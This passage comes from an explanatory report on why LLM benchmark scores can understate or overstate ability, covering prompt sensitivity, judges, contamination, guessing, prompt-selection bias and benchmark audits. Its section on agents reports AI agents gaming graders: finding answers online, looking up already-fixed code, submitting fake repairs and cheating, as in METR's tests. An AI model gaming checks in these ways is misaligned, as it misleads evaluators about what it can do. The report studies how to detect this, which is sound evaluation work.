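|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | one open, three commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, switching to the LLM judge also meant letting the models write their answers, so the comparison changed two things at once. Gemma-2's result shows that its written answers were steady and that its option probabilities were a poor guide to them. It doesn't show that an LLM judge is needed to read those answers, because a good text-matching pattern might have worked as well.

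NarrativeQA and MATH give cleaner evidence because the rules and the judge both marked written replies. On NarrativeQA, the word-overlap rule gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years", and using the judge instead made the rankings much steadier. On MATH, the rule-based marker already checked for symbolic equivalence, and its rankings were as steady as the judge's. This suggests that rigid marking makes rankings less steady only when it fails to recognise correct answers.

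Even with the judge, the order of the four open models on GPQA-Diamond changed considerably. Swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers the correlation to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 means that some changes were larger. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes the three commercial models, which are probably far enough ahead of the open ones that part of the order is easy to preserve.

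The judge can also add variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. For the other six models, the two judges gave very similar results.

The steadiness is not limited to newer models. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the same generation as the models in the 2023 study, improved in the same way. Its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

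### Steady averages can hide changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The share of questions that were either always right or always wrong was 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA-Diamond. Gemma-2's success on nearly half of the GPQA-Diamond questions therefore depended on the template, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Average accuracy can stay almost the same despite these changes, because the answers gained under a new template offset the answers lost.

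Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a Meta-led study first released in March and revised in October, measure these hidden changes. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They split its variance over all questions and prompt versions into two parts:

total variance = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

The first part is large when some questions are always easy for the model and others are always hard. The second part is large when the model answers the same question correctly sometimes and incorrectly at other times. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. Here is an invented example with four questions and two prompts.

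| Question | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | wrong | right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |

The total variance is 0.25, with 0.125 between questions and 0.125 within them, so the brittleness score is 50%. But the model scores 50% under both prompts, so an evaluator who looked only at the averages would find no effect of the prompt.

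In *Brittlebench*, differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half the variance for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits on the effect of the prompt. *Brittlebench* ran each version only once, so the figures also include variation that would have occurred if the same prompt had been repeated. They also include errors from answers the scoring software failed to read.

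Random variation can make a model look sensitive to a test's format. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam. Shuffling the answer options barely changed the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, which rose from 56.7% to 57.5%, but the model missed 150 questions it had previously got right and got 158 right that it had previously missed. The shuffling may have added little to the model's usual inconsistency, since when Ku asked it each question five times with nothing changed, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them. For GPT-5, shuffling changed the result on only five questions.

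### Rewording a question and damaging it

Romanou and colleagues argue that clean benchmarks overestimate how well models will do with real users, who make typing mistakes. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. They introduced errors (typos, missing small words or stray spaces), padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, added material such as a persona, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table shows the average number of points lost under the worst alteration of each kind, for four of the eight models they tested.

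| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 6.5 points when the researchers scattered runs of spaces through the text and by 4.3 when they added typos. Paraphrasing lowered it by at most 0.4 points, which is probably meaningless, since putting five spaces at each end of the prompt raised it by 1.5. The larger losses seem to reflect real difficulty in reading the question, because there is no obvious reason why stray spaces in a question would make the model write its answer in a form the scoring software can't read.

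They are weaker evidence about everyday use, though. The default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, and few people make that many. An LLM judge found that only five of 2,400 altered questions had lost information needed for the answer, but a question can remain answerable and still be much harder to read. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as the researchers added more typos, so one or two in an ordinary message should lower it much less. The small effect of paraphrasing may also understate how sensitive models are to wording, since GPT-4o could have made some questions clearer.

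Llama-3.1-8B's losses from padding, which produced the paper's headline figure of about 21%, are more suspicious. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, the model averaged 10.7% across the six benchmarks, well below the roughly 20% to 25% expected from guessing. The software accepted an answer only from inside a special tag, so the most likely explanation is that many replies contained no answer the software could read. Some of the apparent fragility therefore probably comes from the scoring method.

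On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the models copied damage from the prompt into their code. When the prompt contained split words, a model might write "numbe r" for the variable "number". A lenient reader could see that the plan was right, but the program wouldn't run, so this is a failure of the model, not of the scoring method.

A single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two neighbours swapped places, which lowers the rank correlation only from 1 to 0.94. Without worked examples, the average correlation with the original ranking ranged from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation to 0.63–0.67 for quotation marks and blank lines. Most buyers could ignore the effect of spaces around punctuation, but not that of quotation marks or blank lines.

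GPT-5 lost 5.7 points from paraphrasing, but the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. Ku tested it with reasoning on, using three prompts: a bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. It scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Claude Opus 4's scores were equally close together, and for both models Ku could rule out differences of more than two points between prompts.

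These scores were too close to perfect for a better prompt to raise them much, but a worse prompt could have lowered them a lot, and none did. However, the exam was easy for these models, and a different prompt is unlikely to change an answer that a model is nearly certain of. Two small models that scored around 60% also showed no significant effect, but their answers varied too much to rule one out.

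### Comparisons that change several things at once

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), a more recent study, seems to support the older, more alarming picture. It tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations. In 24 of these, the model wrote its answer, with the configurations combining four formats with six orders of the options. The other two used likelihood scoring. Depending on the configuration, gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%. Four models came first at least once, though two of them did so in only one configuration each, by margins of one question and three questions.

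Parupudi then varied one choice at a time, starting from a reference configuration with lettered options and written answers. On average, models got 60% of questions right under every option order tested, 40% under every format and 31% under every scoring method. The scoring method therefore mattered most, even though it had the fewest variants.

However, the two likelihood configurations also changed the prompt to the cloze format described earlier, which did not show the model the options. The 31% therefore reflects a change in the task as well as the scoring, much like the multiple-choice comparison in *Flaw or Artifact?*.

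The written formats raise a similar doubt. With lettered options in their original order, gemma4-31b came first with 88%. With numbered options it scored no more than about 60%, and qwen3-14b came first. The two prompts differ in more than their labels, although Parupudi treats them as a matched pair. The lettered version tells the model to answer "with the letter only", while the numbered version just ends with "Answer (1-4):". A model is more likely to answer the numbered version with a sentence, and the software cut every reply off after eight tokens and marked a numbered reply wrong if no number had appeared by then. The software could also misread lettered replies, because it converted them to capitals and looked for a lone A, B, C or D, so it could take the word "a" in a sentence for option A.

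It is unclear how much of the drop these faults explain. The published data include a count of unreadable replies for each question, but the paper does not separate them from wrong answers and leaves that to future work.

One unsuitable configuration can also make nearly every answer look fragile. On average, the models got only 11% of the questions right under all 26 configurations. That share cannot exceed a model's worst score, so a configuration in which gemma4-31b gets 31% right rules out at least 69% of the questions, however consistent the model is under the other 25. The same problem weakens the paper's finding that models ranked next to each other are tied on the questions both answer consistently. Only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions qualified for each pair.

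### How far the findings agree

There is strong evidence that poor marking exaggerates sensitivity to prompts. Several of the largest swings came with likelihood scoring or with rules that recognised only one form of answer, and better marking of written replies made the rankings on NarrativeQA steadier. But *Flaw or Artifact?* changed the template and not the question, whereas *Brittlebench* altered the question. A model can perform steadily when an evaluator rewords the instructions and still struggle when the question contains typos.

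Sensitivity to wording also depends on the model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which examined 50 open models, found less sensitivity in larger models and in those with further training on examples of good answers, though Sclar and colleagues found that neither size nor instruction training eliminated it. For a strong reasoning model with clean questions and sound marking, ordinary rewording probably changes the average score by a point or two at most. For a small model, or for questions near the limit of a model's ability, individual answers will change much more often than the average suggests.

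### A two-step test

An evaluator can tell whether the model or the scoring method is fragile on a particular test by changing the prompt and the scoring method separately. This requires several prompts that ask for the same thing and a saved copy of every reply.

1. Hold the outputs fixed and change the marking. Mark the same saved replies with the benchmark's own rule, with a more careful rule, and with an LLM judge that has the reference answers. Any difference must come from the marking, since nothing else has changed.

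2. Hold the marking fixed and change the prompt. Use the method that agrees best with a hand-marked sample, and compare the scores under the different prompts.

If s(p, g) is the score when prompt p produced the replies and method g marked them, the two spreads are:

marking spread for prompt p = highest s(p, g) − lowest s(p, g), over all methods g

prompt spread for method g = highest s(p, g) − lowest s(p, g), over all prompts p

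In this invented example, two models look equally good under prompt A, but both do worse under prompts B and C when scored with a strict rule.

| Prompt | Model X, strict rule | Model X, judge | Model Y, strict rule | Model Y, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| B | 52% | 79% | 60% | 62% |
| C | 61% | 81% | 66% | 68% |
| Prompt spread | 26 points | 2 points | 18 points | 18 points |

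For model X, the strict rule and the judge give scores that differ by 2 points under prompt A but by 27 under prompt B. The judge's scores are almost the same across prompts, so the difference between prompts comes mostly from the strict rule. For model Y, the two methods never differ by more than 2 points, and both show an 18-point drop under prompt B, because the model's replies are worse under that prompt.

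The hand-marked sample should include plenty of replies that the rule and the judge score differently, such as model X's under prompt B. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether the judge is finding answers that the rule missed or giving credit to replies that contain none, as some judges did with "Thought process:". The evaluator should also read model Y's replies. If prompt B makes the model write more and the token limit cuts it off, a higher limit may remove the drop in score, and it would be a mistake to call the model fragile.

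Before interpreting the spread in scores across prompts, the evaluator should run one prompt several times to see how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same. It also helps to count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, both between repeats and between prompts. If a new prompt changes no more answers than a repeat does, there is no sign that the prompt matters, even if many answers change.

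The test also needs enough questions. On a single 77-question exam, one of Ku's small models scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

The number of prompts affects the result too. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the gap between the best and worst formats by at least five points on about 17% of their tasks. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same prompts. Reworded instructions and damaged questions should be in separate sets, since a model may handle one well and the other badly.

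The first step is hard to apply to likelihood scoring, which leaves no reply to mark again. The evaluator can instead give the model each prompt twice, once to record the most probable option and once to let it write an answer, and count how often the two differ. If they often differ, a swing in the likelihood score is weak evidence about the answers a user would see.

The first step needs no new runs of the model, so it makes sense to do it before testing more prompts. If the replies really get worse under some prompts, the evaluator should report the scores for every prompt tested, because a user may well write something closer to prompt B than to prompt A.

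## Guarding against scores that are too high

Some methods for correcting low scores can raise them above the model's real ability. If testers try many prompts and keep the best score, that score may be partly luck. A longer run gives an agent more time to find a loophole, and a lenient LLM judge accepts wrong answers. Standard tests also have errors in the model's favour, such as options that give the answer away. Scores understate ability overall only if all these effects raise scores by less than other problems lower them.

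### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on internet text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. A model can then recall an answer without working it out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models for this contamination by letting them keep writing after they answered a test question. Some wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, although neither was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems with the official solutions, and copied a typo. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, less than 1% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA.

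The study then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 or less. The recalculation probably exaggerates how much ERNIE gained from these questions, because it assumes the model could not have solved any of them. ERNIE's recalculated score on GSM8K is 17%, and a capable base model could surely solve more school maths problems than that without having memorised them. But the recalculation also misses questions that a model has memorised without reproducing them word for word.

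Evaluators can also look for contamination by comparing scores on old and new questions, as long as they allow for differences in difficulty. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 versions of the AIME maths exam. They used human contestants' scores to work out what 2024 score to expect from each model, given its 2025 score. Many models beat the expected score, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by about 40%. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition. Even the 2025 AIME wasn't entirely new, since eight of its 30 problems resembled ones already online.

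A drop in score on new questions is hard to interpret without adjusting for difficulty. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% on those from 2025. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and it got every new problem it finished right. The paper concludes that the new problems were probably harder or less familiar in style. However, a model may also finish sooner on a problem it has memorised, so this doesn't rule out contamination. The paper also reports signs of memorisation in the unfinished replies, because 6.6% of those on old problems were correct and none of those on new problems were. But with only 19 unfinished replies on new problems, a true rate of 6.6% would produce no correct ones about 27% of the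 time.

Small changes to familiar tasks can also reveal contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran MaxxBench, which alters 89 existing programming tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. On nine of the 63 tasks in another benchmark, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on one. For example, it listed the vocal ranges that the tests expected of a four-part choral piece. It may have guessed these, since textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, and stronger models generally guess better.

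Several other studies found little or no drop on new questions. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources newer than their training data, although GPT-5.4 had only three such questions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on recent exams. In *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), pass rates were 3.5% lower on average for data science tasks from after June 2024. This is weaker evidence, because models as recent as GPT-5.4 have very probably trained on text from after that date, so the newer tasks may be contaminated too. Contamination seems to vary widely between models and benchmarks, so no single correction will suit every score.

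Contamination changes rankings less often than it changes scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' results on original questions and on paraphrases that test the same skill. They first checked the method on small models deliberately trained on test questions. After a correction for differences in difficulty, these models scored 18.7 points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases. The correction matters because the HellaSwag paraphrases were harder, and even clean models scored about 21 points lower on them.

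Across 47 public models, the rankings from original and paraphrased questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. In a simulation, rankings began to change noticeably only when contamination gave some models an advantage of about 16 points over others. Most of the public models were far below that level, but they date from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3. ERNIE's loss of 16.6 points suggests that a recent model can have an advantage that large.

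Contamination can also offset errors that make scores too low. OpenAI found that one of SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests requires a name the task never mentions, and that GPT-5.2 passed by recalling the name from the software's release notes. An equally skilled programming model without that memory would have failed. Correcting only the faulty tests, or only the contamination, could therefore make the score less accurate.

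### Correct answers by luck

On a multiple-choice test, a model will get some questions right by guessing. Suppose it knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Then

accuracy = K + (1 − K)/k

and solving for K gives

K = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 70% on four-option questions to (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 60%. This corresponds to a model that can answer 60 of 100 questions and gets ten of the other 40 right by chance. With ten options, 70% becomes about 67%.

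The correction widens the gaps between models that took the same test but doesn't change their order. On a test with four options per question, for example, scores of 70% and 67% become 60% and 56%.

Models rarely guess evenly, though. One that knows 40% of the answers and can narrow every other question down to two options will also score 70%, and the formula will credit it with knowing 60%. The formula also assumes that every question received an answer. If the software could not read some replies, those replies had no chance of a lucky mark, and the evaluator should use this version instead:

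corrected score = right answers − wrong answers/(k − 1)

With 70 right answers, 20 wrong ones and ten unreadable replies on a four-option test, the corrected score is 63.3, not 60.

Removing the answer options is a better check because it also prevents the model from using clues in them. On a subset of *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of understanding long online discussions, removing the options lowered accuracy by 7.6 points but did not change the ranking of the models. Chandak and colleagues found a much larger drop, of more than 20 points, on GPQA-Diamond.

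### Choosing the best prompt on the test questions

The best score among several prompts is partly luck, as noted earlier, and the size of the effect can be calculated. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of its score on 1,000 questions is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) = 1.45 percentage points

Suppose five prompts are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest of the five scores will then be too high by 1.16 standard errors on average, or about 1.7 points. The table shows how this bias grows with more prompts and fewer questions.

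| Equally good prompts tried | Bias with 100 questions | Bias with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 8.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |

The real bias is usually smaller, because evaluators try every prompt on the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help one prompt beat another. If r is the correlation between the prompts' errors, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from 1.7 points to about 0.8. The bias also shrinks if one prompt is much better than the rest, since it will score highest without luck.

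On a large benchmark, the bias from choosing the best-scoring prompt is too small to explain the biggest gains from better prompts, such as the 12.6 points that Qwen3 4B gained on the HELM tests. But on GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, choosing among five prompts could raise the score by as much as 3.8 points even if no prompt was better than the others. Choosing among scaffolds, temperatures or numbers of worked examples causes the same bias.

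Choosing the prompt on separate questions removes the bias and makes the final score only slightly less precise. If an evaluator uses 300 of the 1,000 questions to choose the prompt and the other 700 to score the model, the standard error of the score rises from 1.45 points to 1.73.

### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

An agent can run programs, read files and sometimes search the internet, so it may pass the automatic check without doing the task. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, searched its own test logs for such cases and published the results in late 2025. It distinguishes solution contamination, where the agent finds the answer during the test, from grader gaming, where the agent passes the check without solving the problem.

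On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found answers online in three cases and o3 in one. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a later version of the software in which the fault was already fixed. o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that clearly would not have worked as real repairs. On a third benchmark, several models produced the effect that the marking program checked for without using the software weakness they were supposed to exploit.

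Removing o4-mini's five false successes would lower its score by only one percentage point. But the effect can be much larger when an agent cheats on the tasks that matter most to the result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. The model's estimated time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

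| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may give too low a figure, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on most. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

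An evaluator who sees only the scores can't detect cheating, because runs that involve cheating look like successes. Someone who reads the transcript, the log of everything the agent wrote and did, can see the agent search for a published solution, open a file that holds the answer, or switch off a check that was causing a test to fail.

Reading a few transcripts is rarely enough to find cheating. If an agent cheated on five of 498 tasks, a reader who checked 20 transcripts at random would miss all five about 80% of the time. CAISI therefore recommends using a language model to search all the transcripts. In its own study, people then confirmed every case of successful cheating. The model may still have missed some, so the counts are probably minimums. Failed attempts were much more common and are also worth recording, because a stronger model may succeed with the same method.

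CAISI also advises evaluators to close loopholes, state the rules in the prompt, and agree on what agents may use in each benchmark. Closing loopholes can conflict with good elicitation. CAISI had given agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software the tasks required, and o3 used it to look up the fixes. Cutting off the internet completely would have made some tasks harder because agents couldn't have installed that software. It is better to provide the software in advance, block the rest of the internet, and rerun the affected tasks. The rerun shows whether the agent can solve the tasks without looking up the fixes, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between counting a suspicious run as a failure and leaving it out.

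### High averages and unreliable answers

An accurate average score can still give users too much confidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

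Their strictest measure is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four variants four times. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the probability that four of those six replies, chosen at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The score for a group is the product of this figure over its four questions. A single wrong answer among the group's 24 replies reduces its score from 1 to 5/15, or one-third.

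| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show the hardest things a model can do but not what it can do every time.

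Tests can understate ability and still give scores that are too high, because an average score can be lower than a model's best performance and higher than what it does reliably. Better elicitation can raise both best performance and reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 74.3% at its low reasoning setting and 92.4% at a much higher one, so testing it only at the low setting would have understated its reliability too. More reasoning helped much less with pictures, which matters because mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers.

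The 86% doesn't mean that these models fail 14% of everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had answered wrongly. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final results came out after the researchers had collected the questions. Human raters got 90.8% right in single attempts at the original question in each group, but nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right.

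Inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall, because across the 18 models about half of it came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Kelly and colleagues argue that the models rarely lack the ability, because the top models got at least one answer right in nearly every group. But one correct answer in 16 attempts, spread over four questions, is a low standard. A model that always miscounts the mugs in one picture and always counts them correctly in three others would meet it, but may still have a real gap in its ability.

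Averages can also hide how bad the failures are. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 programs for a 2016 statistics contest. Three didn't run, and eight matched the middle of the human field. Two of the others had average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, which any statistician would have noticed. Perrett and colleagues argue that benchmarks have exaggerated what models can do by ignoring such variation. Their evidence comes from one task and a model that OpenAI has since replaced. They also compared all of the model's working programs with entries that human teams had chosen to submit. Still, a benchmark that scores programs only as right or wrong would treat these errors the same as small ones.

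### When the evaluator helps too much

The more effort an evaluator puts into elicitation, the more reason we have to suspect that the score measures the evaluator's work. Similarly, an examiner who keeps rephrasing a question until the student gets it right learns something, but not how the student would do alone.

Some help clearly does part of the task, such as a hint that someone could write only because they knew the answer. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles from an online forum, some of which came with hints from the people who wrote them. On the puzzles with hints, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 55.3% when given the hints and 44.7% when not, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 50.0% and 35.0%. Scores on puzzles that never had hints changed by at most 1.4 points between the two runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, although only about 40 puzzles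 had hints.

A model that gets a problem right after writing out its working has solved it itself, since the evaluator didn't need to know the answer to raise the token limit. This suggests that correct answers reached with help should count towards a model's score if the help carries no information about the answer and a real user could supply it. To check the first condition, evaluators can ask whether they could have given the same help without the answer key.

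| Help | Carries information about the answer? | Could a user supply it? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tokens, or a request to reason first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worked examples from other questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| A tool for running code | No | Yes, if the product includes one | Yes |
| A message saying that the last answer was wrong | Yes | Only if they can check it themselves | Usually not |
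| A hint from the puzzle's author | Yes | No | No |
| A prompt chosen by its score on the same questions | Yes, a little | No | No |

Feedback that comes from the task doesn't count as help from the evaluator. A programmer's own tests show whether the code runs, so an agent should be able to use those tests too. The correctness messages in McFadyen and colleagues' study did count as help, because they came from the answer key.

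It is harder to decide whether a gain should count when the prompt contains marking criteria, such as the rules that an optimiser added to gpt-6's prompt to raise its financial analysis score. The gain should count if the rules describe what any client would ask for, such as showing the calculation, because a user could write them, but not if the optimiser could find them only by seeing which answers lost marks.

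Help that passes both tests can still take a lot of engineering work. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about AISI's work, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much each extra unit of engineering effort would raise the score. An evaluator can report the score after an hour of work on the prompt and tools, after a day and after a week. A company with no engineers to spare can then use the one-hour score.

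In a safety test, the "real user" is the attacker the evaluator has in mind. Further training and weeks of work on a scaffold count if that attacker would have the resources for them. A published solution to the exact challenge usually doesn't count, even though an attacker could find it online, because the test is meant to predict what the model could do against a target that nobody has broken into yet.

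## Auditing and reporting an evaluation from end to end

A single test can have a poor prompt, a tight token limit, a marking rule that misses answers and a wrong answer key all at once. Berriche and colleagues looked for all of these faults in eight cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They ran ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general-purpose open models, and four open models specialised for security work. They checked each benchmark for 15 kinds of fault. They found a fault in 34 of the 120 combinations of benchmark and kind, and every benchmark had at least two kinds.

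Gaps in the documentation allowed many of these faults. Berriche and colleagues looked up nine settings for each benchmark, such as the prompt, the output limit and the treatment of unreadable answers. The documentation and the published code agreed on 28 of the 72 settings and conflicted on eight. For the other 36, the documentation gave no value. Anyone who runs these benchmarks therefore has to choose some settings themselves, and two careful evaluators can get different scores without either making a mistake.

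### Re-scoring and re-generation

Berriche and colleagues measured the effect of most faults with one of the two steps described earlier, which they call re-scoring and re-generation. Re-scoring applies new extraction, marking or averaging rules to saved replies, while re-generation produces new replies under a different prompt or run settings.

Scoring the same replies under different rules isolates the effect of the rule. For example, the program for RedSage-Bench calculates three scores from each set of replies, and nothing in the release identifies the official one. Primus-Merged, a security model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match, which accepts a reply that begins with the right answer. The model often gave the right letter and then kept writing. For five of the ten models, the three scores were within two points of each other, but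 for the other five, the gaps ranged from 24 to 80 points. An evaluator who tried the rules only on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6, both in the first group, would have concluded that the choice of rule hardly mattered.

Generating new replies is necessary when the fault affects what the model writes, but the results are less exact. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, and a company may have changed a hosted model without changing its name. On CyberMetric, Primus-Merged scored 17.2% when the software always chose the most probable token, and 57.2% with the random sampling that the benchmark's paper specifies. With sampling, the model gained 237 right answers and lost 37 across the 500 questions. With the first setting, it often continued the wording of the instructions and never answered, so a new extraction rule could not have found answers in those replies.

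### Models that never got to answer

The lowest scores in the audit came from runs in which the model could not answer. SecEval's program limits each reply to five tokens, but the service that Berriche and colleagues used for GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The program saved the error messages as replies and searched them for the letters A to D, and a few accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

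Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on RedSage-Bench because the program ended each reply at the first line break, which came while the model was still reasoning and had not yet answered. It scored 85.9% after a repair that removed this stop sequence, raised the output limit from 100 tokens to 2,048, and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer. Stopping there was enough to cause the zero, but a 100-token limit would probably have cut off much of the reasoning anyway. An evaluator who removed only the stop sequence might have seen little improvement and wrongly decided that the stop sequence was harmless.

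CyberMetric's prompt specifies the answer format "ANSWER: X", where X is a placeholder for a letter. Gemma-4 repeatedly copied this phrase and scored 4.0%, while the security model Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0%. Under a standardised protocol without the placeholder, Gemma-4 scored 95.2% and Foundation-Sec scored 85.2%.

Berriche and colleagues estimate that the placeholder lowered Foundation-Sec's score by 90.9 points, the gap between its score and the median score of the models that had no trouble with the prompt. This assumes that Foundation-Sec is as good as those models. Its gain under the standardised protocol, 84.2 points, is probably a better estimate, although the protocol changed other settings too.

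### A perfect score from two answers

A fault can also raise a score. In one CTI-Bench task, the model must match the description of a software flaw to its category in a standard list. Gemma-4 scored 100% because the scoring program found a category code in only two of its 1,000 replies, both correct, and excluded the other 998 from the total.

If n is the number of questions, v the number of readable replies and c the number of correct ones, then

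c/n = (c/v) × (v/n)

The program reported an accuracy of 100% on the replies it could read (c/v). It could read 0.2% of the replies (v/n), so the share of all replies marked correct was 100% × 0.2%, or 0.2%.

Counting every question removes the inflation, but 0.2% is far too low an estimate of Gemma-4's ability, since it scored 70.9% under the standardised protocol. Many of the original replies were nonsense, such as the same six-digit number over and over. A model that only lacked the knowledge would have named some wrong categories, so something had probably gone wrong in how the model was run. One possible cause is a missing chat template, the set of markers that show a model where each message begins and ends. CTI-Bench's code doesn't define one for models that run locally.

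Accuracy on the readable replies isn't a reliable substitute either, because those replies are not a random sample.

| Model and task | Correct, of readable replies | Correct, of all questions | Standardised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, flaw categories (CTI-Bench) | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| Primus-Nemotron, software weaknesses (SECURE) | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
| Primus-Merged, multiple choice (CTI-Bench) | 17.6% | 0.2% | 45.0% |

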